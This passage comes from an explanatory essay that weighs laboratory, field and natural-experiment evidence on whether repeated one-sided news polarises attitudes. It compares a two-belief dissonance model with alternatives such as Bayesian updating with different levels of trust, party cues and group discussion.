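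The figure of 13% can't be applied to real politicians, because participants had known their favourite for only seven minutes when the bad news started. Redlawsk and colleagues expect committed partisans to hold out for much longer. Their experiment also varied the share of bad news, and each item was a different piece of information. Ten reports that a candidate opposes the same vaccine might do less damage than ten different pieces of bad news.

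### How the curves compare with the model's

Zafeiris's equations imply that when people's attitudes already fit the news, each report strengthens those attitudes more than the one before. Suppose both of a person's attitudes have a size of 0.3, ρ is 0.1 and every report takes effect. The first five reports add 0.05 to each attitude, the next five add 0.07 and the five after that add 0.11. The attitudes reach the limit after 25 reports. If strong attitudes resist change, as they do in the full model, growth is fastest at a size of about 0.67 and then slows. People whose attitudes clash with the news should become more neutral before they become extreme.

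| Experiment | What people encountered repeatedly | Number of times | Effect | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zajonc and colleagues | Photographs of strangers | 0 to 25 | Ratings rise, unless a bad label comes with each showing | One session |
| Mrkva and Van Boven | Characters, words and images | 0, 3 or 9 | Extremity rises slightly, then levels off | One session |
| Downing and colleagues | Their own spoken opinion | 0, 1, 3 or 5 | Extremity rises | One session |
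| Cacioppo and Petty | One recorded argument | 1, 3 or 5 | Agreement rises, then falls | One session |
| Hasher and colleagues | Plausible statements | 3 | Statements seem truer, mostly after the first repetition | Four weeks |
| Redlawsk and colleagues | Different bad facts about a candidate | Varied by share, not number | Little change, then a fall in support | 25 minutes |

Each additional repetition mostly has a smaller effect than the one before, whereas the model predicts a growing effect for people whose attitudes fit the news. The spoken opinions are a possible exception. Extremity rose by 0.4 points between one statement and three, and by 0.9 between three and five. But a straight line fits the data about as well as an accelerating curve, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

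None of these experiments rules out the model's curve, because they cover too little of it. Under the model, five reports should add only 0.05 in the example above. Seeing a meaningless character nine times had about the same effect, and stating one's own opinion five times had a larger one. A change of this size after a few news reports would therefore not show whether reassurance was responsible. Researchers would need to continue the experiment long enough to see whether the effect kept growing, and to show that both attitudes moved together.

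The experiments also don't show that people stay more extreme. Downing and colleagues suspected that the effect of repeated expression would wear off, but did not test this. In Zafeiris's model, attitudes never fade between reports, and adding even a little fading changes the outcome. If attitudes lose 3% of their size between reports, an attitude of size 0.3 stays about the same, because a report that fits it adds 3%. People with weaker attitudes drift back towards neutral however many reports they hear, and only those with stronger ones can become extreme.

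The timing of news would then matter as well as the amount. A hundred attacks on the vaccine in one year might push a moderate audience to the extremes, while the same hundred spread over twenty years might leave most people's views unchanged. Closely spaced reports would leave less time for attitudes to fade, but they would also make people more likely to get bored and stop listening.

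## News exposure outside the laboratory

Voters in Redlawsk and colleagues' simulated primary followed the news for 25 minutes, whereas field experiments have tracked people through weeks or months of real news. Researchers change what a randomly chosen group of participants watches or reads, and later compare their attitudes with those of participants whose news stayed the same. Because the groups are assigned at random, people with extreme views can't concentrate in one group by choosing its news.

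Four such experiments are large or long enough to bear on the claim. Bail, Argyle and colleagues paid American Democrats and Republicans to follow a Twitter account that passed on messages from the other side (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch its rival CNN (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the number of Facebook posts that people saw from sources sharing their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues ran the longest experiment, in Türkiye, where they gave people news from outlets on the opposite side (*Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*,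 2025).

| Experiment | Change in news | Duration | People | Effect on political views | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing messages on Twitter | One month, 2017 | 1,239 | Republicans 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale; no clear change among Democrats | Not reported |
| Broockman and Kalla | CNN for Fox News viewers | Four weeks, 2020 | 763 | Trump's rating 3 points lower; views on policing, race and climate change largely the same | None |
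| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | Three months, 2020 | 23,377 | None detected | None detected |
| Bowles and colleagues | Opposing online news | Seven months, 2021–22 | 4,720 | Support for the ruling party moved 0.14 to 0.19 points towards the outlet's side on a five-point scale | Lower after four months, no difference after seven |

### Fox viewers who watched CNN

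Broockman and Kalla's participants were strongly conservative and had been watching an average of 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of them received $15 for every hour of CNN they watched, and the other 459 did not change their viewing habits. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. To earn the money, they had to pass quizzes on what they had seen.

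Both channels carried one-sided news in the sense the claim requires. That month, Fox focused on racial protests and portrayed Democrats as allies of violent protesters, while CNN focused on the COVID-19 pandemic and President Trump's failures in handling it.

Three days after the payments ended, the two groups differed on many of these subjects. The CNN group was less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, or that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. They also thought a little less of Trump. In Picot's interview *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla put the fall at 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. They found no effect on how people voted.

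Whether this supports the two-belief model depends on which two things we take the news to connect. Suppose they are Trump, whom a viewer rates at +0.8, and the mishandling of the pandemic, rated at -0.6. CNN presents the two as belonging together (K = +1), so C = 0.8 × (-0.6) × 1 = -0.48. Dissonance should then lower the viewer's opinion of Trump and make the viewer mind the mishandling less. The CNN group's opinion of Trump did fall, but the group came to see COVID-19 as a more important threat. Seeing the threat as more important is not quite the same as minding the mishandling more, since a person can think a problem important without feeling more strongly about who mishandled it.

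The two things could also be Trump and CNN itself, just as Paul's favourite blog was one of the two things in Zafeiris's example. Most participants disliked CNN. An attack by a channel they dislike on a president they like is consistent with both attitudes, giving C = 0.8 × (-0.6) × (-1) = +0.48. Reassurance should have made them fonder of Trump and more hostile to CNN, but they grew cooler towards Trump and their opinion of CNN did not change.

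Broockman and Kalla propose a simpler explanation, which they call partisan coverage filtering. Each channel leaves out facts that embarrass its own side, so people who switch channels learn things they had not heard. Viewers in the CNN group became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump. This kind of learning can change an opinion without any discomfort.

Two months later the viewers had almost completely gone back to Fox and to their old opinions. They were again watching 14 hours a week of news that fitted their original attitudes, which would push them back in Zafeiris's model. The reversal therefore does not establish that attitudes fade once the reports stop, a finding that would be a problem for the fourth step of the claim. The experiment does count against the idea that strong attitudes never change, because the participants were overwhelmingly Trump supporters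 and some of them must have changed their views.

The researchers recruited only people who were willing to watch another channel for at least an hour a week. Fox viewers who refuse to watch CNN might react worse to it.

### Republicans who became more conservative

Bail and colleagues found the opposite reaction on Twitter. They built automated accounts that reposted 24 messages a day, drawn at random from 4,176 politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups. They offered participants $11 to follow the account that shared the opposing side's messages for a month, and up to $18 more to complete weekly surveys with questions about the messages. Everyone answered the same ten policy questions before and after.

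The 0.12-point shift among Republicans, about 0.11 standard deviations, is an average over everyone the researchers invited to follow the liberal account, including the 43% who declined. Bail and colleagues also estimate a shift of 0.60 points among the 53 Republicans who answered every question about the messages correctly. This type of estimate attributes the difference between the randomly assigned groups to the people who complied, so it grows as the definition of compliance gets stricter. It therefore can't establish that attentive readers reacted more strongly than inattentive ones.

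The evidence that the two parties reacted differently is also weaker than it looks. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, but the difference between the parties' reactions is only at the edge of statistical significance in the published figures.

The two-belief model could explain the Republicans' reaction if liberal politicians are one of the two things. Republicans dislike these politicians and so find their attacks on conservative policies reassuring. But the same reasoning gave the wrong answer for CNN viewers. Without a rule for choosing the pair in advance, the model can fit both moderation and backfire.

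Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism. They acknowledge that Republicans might have reacted simply to seeing more politics, or to seeing more messages from women and ethnic minorities. Prominent politicians and commentators also hold more extreme views than ordinary voters, so messages from ordinary Democrats might have provoked a weaker reaction.

Two similar experiments on Facebook found no backfire. As Bowles and colleagues summarise them, a 2021 study by Ro'ee Levy had people follow outlets from the other political side for two months, which reduced affective polarisation but did not change political opinions. A second 2021 study, by Guess and colleagues, also changed people's browser homepage and found no effect on affective polarisation or political opinions.

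### Less like-minded content on Facebook

For about half of their participants, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking in the Facebook feed of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Participants did not know which group they were in. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. On an average day, the treated group had 92 views of like-minded content per person, compared with 143 in the control group.

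Most of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning, whose share of the feed rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. The share from sources on the opposing side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

Surveys after the election measured eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differences between the groups were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth was 0.056, with slightly more ideologically consistent voting among people who saw less like-minded content. For every outcome, Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

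This is strong evidence that like-minded posts on Facebook were not holding people at the extremes from one month to the next, but much weaker evidence against Zafeiris's model. In that model, an agent at an extreme stays there when the news stops, so reducing exposure should make no difference, and none appeared. The informative experiment would give moderate people more news that agrees with them. Nyhan and colleagues decided against this for ethical reasons, and warn that adding such content might increase polarisation more than removing it reduces it.

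The change also removed little news. News makes up 6.7% of the median Facebook user's feed. If the missing content contained the same share, people in the treatment group missed three or four like-minded news items a day, or about 300 over the three months. Those items would have covered many subjects, from the election to local crime, so few would have connected any particular politician with any particular policy.

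### Seven months of news from the other side in Türkiye

Türkiye's ruling party, the AKP, controls much of the mainstream press, and people's politics strongly predict which outlets they trust. Bowles and colleagues assigned most of their participants either to a comparison group or to an outlet on the opposing political side. Those assigned to an outlet followed it on social media and received its headlines each week through a phone app. They could also earn rewards in monthly quizzes on its stories.

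People's views shifted towards those of the outlet they followed. Government supporters who followed an anti-government outlet became 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for the governing AKP, and government opponents who followed a pro-government outlet became 5 points more likely. These opponents also rated the government's performance on eight contentious issues 0.18 standard deviations higher. Strong partisans shifted somewhat less than weak ones, apparently because they read less of the opposing news. Among people who read it, the effects were similar for both groups, which again suggests that strong attitudes are not especially hard to shift.

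In the study by Bowles and colleagues, government opponents who followed pro-government news had become somewhat more negative about the AKP after four months, but three months later they were more positive than the comparison group. If the study had ended at four months, it would have reported backfire. Redlawsk and colleagues thought they saw the same sequence in voters, who at first defended a candidate and later changed their minds. The two-belief model does not produce this early hardening of views.

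Affective polarisation was lower at four months, but the reduction had disappeared by the end, when people's opinions of the parties were still shifting. Measuring only dislike of the other side would therefore have missed the change in views.

The effect of pro-government news on attitudes to the parties persisted more than a year after the experiment, while the effect of anti-government news had disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that news can have lasting effects, but it doesn't show that attitudes last after exposure stops, because participants were still reading more news from the other side a year after the rewards ended.

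Bowles and colleagues classified about 150,000 stories to find out why pro-government outlets were more persuasive. These outlets covered a wider range of subjects, and more of their stories leaned against their own side. Participants found them more varied and entertaining. The most durable change therefore came from news that was less uniform than the news described in the claim. That change brought opponents of the government closer to its supporters.

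### When terrain decides who can watch

To study exposure over longer periods, researchers often compare places where geography determines who can receive a broadcast. A hill between a transmitter and a village can block a signal that reaches the next village. If the two villages are otherwise alike, a difference in how they vote may be due to the broadcasts. Economists and political scientists call this a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher, divided the population.

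Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, studied Russian television in Ukraine. Analogue signals from Russia spilled over the border, and some Ukrainian settlements received them clearly while their neighbours received nothing. The researchers compared how these settlements voted in the presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, held after President Yanukovych left office and Russia annexed Crimea. They also surveyed individuals about their viewing, attitudes and votes.

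Reception of the broadcasts substantially raised the average vote for parties and candidates with a pro-Russian agenda, but Peisakhin and Rozenas explain that the effect depended on voters' earlier leanings. Those who had supported pro-Russian candidates were the most likely to be swayed, while those who had been hostile to Russia were either unaffected or became more opposed. The researchers conclude that the broadcasts increased polarisation.

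The fifth step predicts this pattern, which comes from real news coverage of a conflict. In the two-belief model, though, the pattern would not need dissonance. Suppose the broadcasts presented Russia and the new government in Kyiv as opponents (K = -1). A viewer at +0.6 on Russia and -0.5 on the government gets C = 0.6 × (-0.5) × (-1) = +0.30, and so does a viewer at -0.6 and +0.5. The news fits both viewers' beliefs, and reassurance drives them to opposite extremes. People who liked both Russia and the new government, or disliked both, should feel dissonance, but grouping voters by their past support for pro-Russian candidates does not identify them.

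Several other things could produce the same pattern.

- **Choice of channel.** A signal gives people the chance to watch, and those who already favoured Russia probably watched more. If everyone who watched moved equally, past supporters would still have changed more on average. This would explain why many opponents did not react, though not why some turned further against Russia.
- **Trust.** People who regard a channel as enemy propaganda may treat its praise of a candidate as a reason to vote for someone else.
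- **Differences between places.** Settlements with good reception might also have closer economic or family ties to Russia. Comparing neighbouring settlements reduces this problem but can't remove every such difference.
- **Turnout.** Broadcasts might persuade nobody and simply encourage existing supporters to vote. Peisakhin and Rozenas used their survey to check this, and found that attitudes had changed too.

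Votes are also a crude measure of extremity, because someone who slightly prefers a pro-Russian candidate and someone who strongly supports that candidate each cast one vote. If broadcasts moved undecided people slightly in each direction, election results in places with different histories would diverge even though hardly anyone had become extreme.

### Radio in Germany

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used differences in radio reception to study how political broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. Under the Weimar Republic, the government controlled political news on the radio and used it against the Nazis, and support for them grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the government used radio to campaign for the Nazis, and the effect of radio reversed in the election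 that March.

That reversal makes the design stronger than a single comparison of places. If towns with good reception had been richer or more liberal, this should have held down the Nazi vote both before and after January 1933. A fixed difference can't easily explain why the effect reversed when the broadcasts' political slant did. However, the result is ordinary persuasion, with the average listener moving in the direction the broadcasts favoured.

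Once the dictatorship was in place, the effect of anti-Semitic broadcasts depended on local history. They led to more anti-Semitic acts, and more denunciations of Jews to the authorities, in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but had a negative effect where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

The results clearly resemble the fifth step, but the outcomes are acts rather than attitudes, and people in a dictatorship have many reasons to act or hold back. In a town with a history of anti-Semitism, people who already hated their Jewish neighbours may have concluded from the broadcasts that nobody would punish them, and could then have behaved differently without becoming more extreme. The negative effect elsewhere is harder to explain this way and suggests that some listeners recoiled from the message.

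Both studies compare places as well as people. If a region's history inclines most of its inhabitants towards one view, they will also hear that view from family, employers and local politicians. Broadcasts may then start conversations that lead to different conclusions in different towns. In the simulations of Kovács and colleagues, talk between friends can divide a population without any broadcast. Researchers can use terrain to separate the effect of having a signal from the effect of living elsewhere, but not the effect of watching a programme from the effect of talking about it afterwards.

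The field experiments mostly found that opposing news moderates people, while the broadcasts in Ukraine and Nazi Germany pushed some of their audience further from the views they promoted. The circumstances may account for much of this difference. Russian television reached Ukrainians during a conflict with Russia, and nobody paid them to watch closely, whereas Broockman and Kalla's viewers had to follow the opposing case well enough to pass a quiz. A person who switches away from a hated channel after thirty seconds learns much less about its arguments and may remember only being annoyed.

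### Matching browsing records to surveys

A third way to study exposure is to record what people choose to read and ask about their attitudes more than once. Surveys alone are unreliable because people misremember which news they have seen. In surveys, people with polarised attitudes also report seeing more like-minded news, but Nyhan and colleagues point out that people with extreme views are more likely to seek it out. If researchers know people's attitudes at the start, they can check whether heavy readers of partisan news became more extreme than light readers who started with the same attitudes.

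Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues linked the websites that people in the United States visited to repeated surveys of the same people. Kara-Yakoubian (2021) reports that visiting partisan or centrist news sites did not increase polarisation. Politics and partisan news made up a tiny share of what participants looked at online.

That small share may explain why the study found no effect, because people who rarely see political news are unlikely to drift to an extreme by reading it. It also makes the study a poor test of heavy news exposure, since few participants probably followed the news heavily. Browsing records also miss television, radio and conversation, and a participant who visits one news site a week may have a news channel on all evening.

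Without random assignment, researchers can misjudge the effect of news even when they know people's earlier attitudes. Someone might become angry about immigration after losing a job, and then start reading more about the subject. Researchers would see heavy reading and a more extreme attitude, even though the reading did not cause the change. Conversely, people who feel themselves becoming too angry may cut down on news, which would hide a real effect.

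Researchers also have to avoid confusing polarisation with the perception of it. *Effects of Over-Time Exposure to Partisan Media and Coverage of Polarization* (Heseltine, von Hohenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the growing perception that society is sharply divided as a more pronounced trend than division itself. It treats news as a main reason for this perception, and distinguishes the effect of partisan outlets from the effect of stories about how divided the country is. Someone who reads many such stories could come to believe that everyone else is extreme while their own attitudes stay the same.

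### Weeks and years

Even if an experiment finds no effect over a few weeks, there could still be a large effect over years. For an extreme example in the two-belief model, suppose both of a person's attitudes are at 0.3, one fitting report arrives each day, every report takes effect, and ρ is 0.01.

| Time | Size of both attitudes |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 |
| One month | 0.33 |
| Six months | 0.65 |
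| Eight months | 1 |

If attitudes in the population have a standard deviation of 0.5, the change in the first month is 0.06 standard deviations. Even Nyhan and colleagues, with more than 23,000 participants, could confidently rule out only effects at least twice that size. If ρ is 0.001, the person would need more than six years to reach the limit, and the first month would add 0.003.

The Facebook study could also miss an effect that grows steadily, without the model's acceleration. An increase of 0.1 standard deviations every three months is too small for the study to exclude with confidence, but it would add up to 2 standard deviations in five years. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design can't capture cumulative effects over years.

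This argument is a reason not to reject the claim on the basis of short experiments, but it isn't evidence for the claim. Small effects add up only if they last, and the limited evidence on whether they do is mixed. Within two months, the CNN group's opinions had returned to where they started. In Türkiye, only one of the two kinds of news had effects that lasted more than a year.

### People who have already heard it

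People who take part in news experiments tend to follow a lot of news already. Broockman and Kalla chose heavy viewers of Fox. Participants in the Facebook study used the site more than the average user and saw more like-minded content, although the researchers weighted their results to correct for this.

Such people may have little room to become more extreme, a problem that Taber and Lodge suspected in earlier laboratory studies. If years of news had polarised heavy viewers before the experiment, another month of it would not polarise them further, and the researchers would correctly report no effect. In Zafeiris's model, an audience already at the two extremes looks exactly like one that news can't influence.

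A ceiling of this sort limits only movement outwards, and heavy viewers have plenty of room to move back towards the centre. The changes in the CNN study must therefore have been small for another reason, such as distrust of the channel or the many opinions that participants already held about Trump.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest studying new users of social media. Studying new topics might work equally well. Even people who watch the news all day start near neutral on an unknown politician or a new vaccine, and researchers could follow them from the first report. Ukrainians had a new government to judge in 2014, but many had been forming opinions about Russia all their lives.

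### What the viewers felt

None of these studies measured dissonance. The second step of the claim concerns what people feel when they encounter a report, but researchers measured votes, ratings and answers to policy questions, usually days, months or years after people had seen the news. A Fox viewer who rated Trump lower after four weeks of CNN may have felt uncomfortable while watching, or may have learned some facts about infection rates without any discomfort.

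The experiments also changed participants' whole news diets. A month of CNN contains reports about hundreds of people and policies, so a change in attitude can't be traced to repeated reports connecting any two of them. Broockman and Kalla came close to collecting the right kind of data. They surveyed both groups five times at random intervals during the month, and used those surveys to quiz the paid viewers on what CNN had shown. The surveys could also have included questions about how uncomfortable a particular story had made the viewers and about their attitudes to the two things it connected.

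## Competing explanations and the tests that separate them

Explanations that don't involve discomfort could also account for the field studies' results. People may reason sensibly but trust different sources. They may dismiss reports they find implausible, or take their opinions from their party or friends. Any of these could leave an audience divided after months of one-sided news.

### Reasoning well from different levels of trust

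Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Under it, a report makes a claim more likely if the source is more likely to publish that report when the claim is true than when it is false. Two people who disagree about the source can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same report. CAS LMU's *Polarization and Disagreement* notes that this can happen even when nobody treats the evidence in a biased way.

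Suppose Carla and David each think there is a 50% chance that a new vaccine causes a certain side effect, and then read on a website that it does. Both believe the site is either reliable (right 90% of the time) or misleading (wrong 90% of the time). Carla thinks there is a 90% chance that it is reliable, and David thinks there is a 20% chance.

If the side effect is real, Carla should expect the site to report it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it isn't real, she should expect the same report with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. She considered the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, so her new probability is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18) = 0.82. For David, the calculation gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so he now thinks the side effect is less likely than before.

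| Reports read | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

These figures apply if the site checks the facts again for each report. If the later reports only copy the first, Carla and David should stay at 0.82 and 0.26.

After a few reports that agree, only two possibilities remain plausible. Either the site is reliable and the side effect is real, or the site is misleading and the side effect isn't real. Another identical report is equally likely in both cases, so it changes nothing. Repetition therefore moves people who start at 50% only as far as their trust in the source. Someone who starts there and gives the site a 60% chance of being reliable should stop at 60%, even after a thousand reports. In the two-belief model, fitting news pushes attitudes all the way to the extremes. People with moderate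 trust would show the difference between the two explanations most clearly.

Updating by Bayes' rule can also produce the same result as reassurance. Someone who starts out 80% sure of the side effect and 60% sure that the site is reliable will end up about 86% sure of both. The two beliefs strengthen each other, as they do in Zafeiris's model, but no pleasant feeling is involved.

David moves away from the report only because he thinks an unreliable site is usually wrong. If he thought such a site guessed, and so was right half the time, one report would raise his belief to 58% and three would raise it to 71%. This milder distrust slows persuasion but doesn't reverse it, which fits most of the field experiments, including those with Fox viewers and Turkish partisans. Explaining the Ukrainians who turned further against Russia would require David's stronger distrust.

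### Evidence that can mean two things

Background beliefs other than trust can also make people read the same evidence differently. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, describe two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes the reverse. If the spectators had agreed about the colours, their opinions of the players would have had to shift in the same direction.

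Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret older studies, including Batson's experiment with Christian readers. A devout reader may expect Christians to face frequent challenges to their faith, so an article attacking it would fit that reader's view of the world. They present this as a possible explanation, because nobody knows what Batson's readers assumed.

One experiment controlled those assumptions by having 417 people diagnose an imaginary patient. The patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought more likely, then saw two test results that pointed to different classes.

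One group saw test results that named a common disease in the class the chart favoured and a rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian should dismiss the rare disease as a testing error and become more certain. When the researchers reminded participants that both tests couldn't be right, 43% of this group became more certain, compared with 22% of a control group whose results named only the classes. A third group saw results that should have made a Bayesian less certain, and 63% of that group became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group.

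Few people have feelings about imaginary diseases, so dissonance and party loyalty are unlikely causes. But many participants did not respond as Bayes' rule requires. Without the reminder, the most common response among participants who should have become more certain was to become less certain.

Some pairs of people can move apart without the whole population polarising. Benoît and Dubra (2019) point out in *Apparent Bias* that if people's readings of ambiguous evidence were unrelated to their existing opinions, other pairs would move closer together and the effects would cancel out. They argue that people's readings are related to their opinions when they formed those opinions from similar evidence.

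The main example is a 1991 study by Scott Plous, whose participants read about a false alarm that briefly put American nuclear forces on heightened alert before officials caught the mistake. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more supportive and opponents became more opposed. People who care most about safeguards will take every caught mistake as good news, while people who care most about breakdowns will take it as bad news. Most of the participants already knew of the incident, so this difference in focus may have helped make them supporters or opponents before the study began. Another such story would then push each side further.

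This account resembles the claim about news, because it predicts that familiar kinds of ambiguous news polarise people and unfamiliar kinds do not. It could explain why people in the experiments by Miller and colleagues reported polarisation on capital punishment but not on affirmative action, if they knew fewer of the arguments about affirmative action. Benoît and Dubra caution that these experiments were not designed to test their theory. Their model also predicts that nearly everyone will eventually agree, because people learn how to interpret the evidence once they have enough of it. Groups that still disagreed after decades of informative news would be evidence against the model.

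### Can a rational person see polarisation coming?

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, raises a problem for all the standard Bayesian accounts, which imply that rational people can't expect their own opinions to move in a particular direction. Before the website publishes anything, David thinks it equally likely to confirm or deny the side effect. A confirmation would move him to 0.26 and a denial to 0.74, which average to his current 0.50. If he knew that the site would confirm the side effect whatever the facts, he would learn nothing from the confirmation.

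Regular viewers of one-sided news can often predict what a channel will say about a politician, and when they can, they should learn nothing from hearing it. Yet people can often foresee how a source will change their beliefs. Dorst gives the example of someone who decides to read only the most alarming climate reports and can tell in advance that this will raise their estimate of future extreme weather.

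Dorst's solution depends on evidence that is clear when it points one way and hard to interpret when it points the other. An example is a string of letters with gaps, which may or may not form a word when completed. Someone who finds a word knows there is one, but someone who finds none may have missed it. Suppose half the strings can be completed, and a person finds the word in half of those, becoming certain each time. When the person misses a word, the string looks somewhat word-like, so 2/3 confidence that there is a word is reasonable. When there is no word, 1/3 is reasonable. The person's average confidence is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or about 58%, although only half the strings can be completed.

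Dorst tested this by tossing coins to decide which strings people saw. One group knew that heads meant a solvable string, and the other knew that tails did. Afterwards, the first group's average confidence that a coin had landed heads was 57.7%, and the second group's was 36.3%. People who drew marbles from urns, a task with weak evidence but little ambiguity, polarised less.

Dorst argues that people are better at finding flaws in evidence against their own side, so even someone who wants only the truth has reason to concentrate on that evidence. The result would look like Taber and Lodge's motivated scepticism. To explain large and predictable shifts in belief, however, Dorst has to assume that people forget the details of each search for flaws, and has to call every step rational even though people could see that the whole series would mislead them. Some philosophers will reject that standard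 of rationality. The theory also applies best to people who examine the news closely, because people do little searching for flaws in headlines they only half hear.

### Deciding what to believe

People can also accept news that seems credible and ignore news that doesn't, without much calculation or any discomfort. The best evidence for this comes from Metzger and colleagues, whose participants' choices of news websites matched their credibility ratings more closely than their discomfort.

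*Partisan Motivated Reasoning and Misinformation in the Media* found that Democrats and Republicans did not judge an article's accuracy by its source alone. They rated an excerpt that was attributed to CNN, Fox News or no source, and that contained either true or false information.

The main difficulty with selective belief as an explanation is that a person who ignores a report keeps the view they already had. The reports people accept can make them more extreme if they keep supplying new reasons, but it is less clear why a tenth account of the same criticism of a vaccine would do so.

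Discomfort may also cause low credibility, in which case the two aren't competing explanations. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people whose wish to reach one conclusion distorts their beliefs about related things. An admirer of a politician may decide that a newspaper is biased because it criticises the politician, and a survey would then record only the distrust. Measuring trust before and after the criticism wouldn't show whether discomfort caused the change, because someone following Bayes' rule would also lose trust in a source that reports something they think improbable. A person who thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and its source 60% likely to be reliable should end up at about 27% for both after many reports.

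### Following the party

A party cue is a signal of where a party stands, such as an endorsement. Voters may follow it as a shortcut, since politicians who usually share their aims have probably looked into the matter. They may also follow it to protect their place in a group, since a voter's opinion of a vaccine may matter a great deal to friends even though it has almost no effect on national policy. The Cultural Cognition Project attributes polarisation over climate change, gun control and the HPV vaccine to reasoning shaped by such groups. It treats political outlook as only a rough indicator of the groups that matter, because few people define themselves by ideology.

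Party cues can be powerful. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, asked 1,500 American partisans about six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians of both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for a proposition when their own party appeared to support it than when the other party did. Reading a reason for the proposition rather than one against it made a difference of only about 5 points.

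This would explain why a politician's supporters turn against a vaccine after the first speech. It gives much less reason to expect a change after the tenth, when everyone already knows the politician's position. It also doesn't explain why some people would keep trusting the vaccine and turn against the politician, as half the population does in Zafeiris's model.

If people are protecting an identity, insults should provoke them more than arguments do. New Instruments' *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment with counterarguments tailored to each participant's beliefs. Calm counterarguments to deeply held beliefs made people less certain and weakened their attitudes, whereas vitriolic ones polarised them. Guess and Coppock had suspected something similar. But an abusive writer may also seem less trustworthy, so the result doesn't show that protecting an identity caused the polarisation.

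Another prediction is that clever people will be better at defending their group's beliefs. The evidence is mixed. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's changes of belief with what Bayes' rule would require and found that more analytical thinkers came closer to it, with little sign that they were more politically biased. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicted their position. On some topics, though, higher ability amplified bias. Complex topics produced more bias than simple ones, and people with more trust in institutions showed less bias.

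### Talking among the like-minded

People who discuss an issue with others who lean the same way often end up with more extreme views, an effect called group polarisation. Psychologists have two main explanations. In the first, social comparison, people learn where the others stand and adjust their own positions to avoid seeming half-hearted. In the second, they change their views because of the arguments they hear.

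Suppose five friends are slightly against a vaccine. Each knows the same two arguments for it, plus three arguments against it that none of the others know. After they talk, each could know fifteen arguments against the vaccine and still only two for it, so all five could reasonably become more opposed. To separate the two explanations, researchers can tell some people only where the others stand and give other people the arguments without saying who believes them.

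Group polarisation could turn separate audiences into opposed camps if each talks mainly among itself, but it doesn't happen in every discussion. *Deliberative Distortions?* examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls, events in which ordinary citizens discuss policy in small groups. The groups did not routinely or strongly move towards the nearer extreme. Deliberative Polls provide balanced briefing material and moderators, which most conversations about the news lack, so this result may be better evidence of how to prevent group polarisation than of how common it is.

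Discussion also combines several causes of polarisation. Friends who meet every week exchange arguments, learn one another's positions and repeat their own opinions. In experiments by Downing and colleagues, repeating an opinion made it more extreme even without discussion.

### Why biased and rational readers look alike

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as reasoning in which people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. Possible motives include reducing dissonance and protecting an identity. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand) argues that the usual experiments often can't establish that such motives influence people's reasoning. People on opposite sides differ in their prior beliefs as well as in what they want to believe,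 and prior beliefs alone can produce the same results.

For example, suppose a study finds that a policy has failed. Two readers initially give the study a 50% chance of being sound, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance of being worthless, meaning right half the time. The first reader began 90% sure that the policy works, and the second 90% sure that it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the first should now give the study a 26% chance of being sound, and the second 62%. Someone who merely wanted the policy to work would also rate the study poorly, so unfair-looking ratings like those Lord and his colleagues collected are compatible with both explanations.

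### News that should teach nothing

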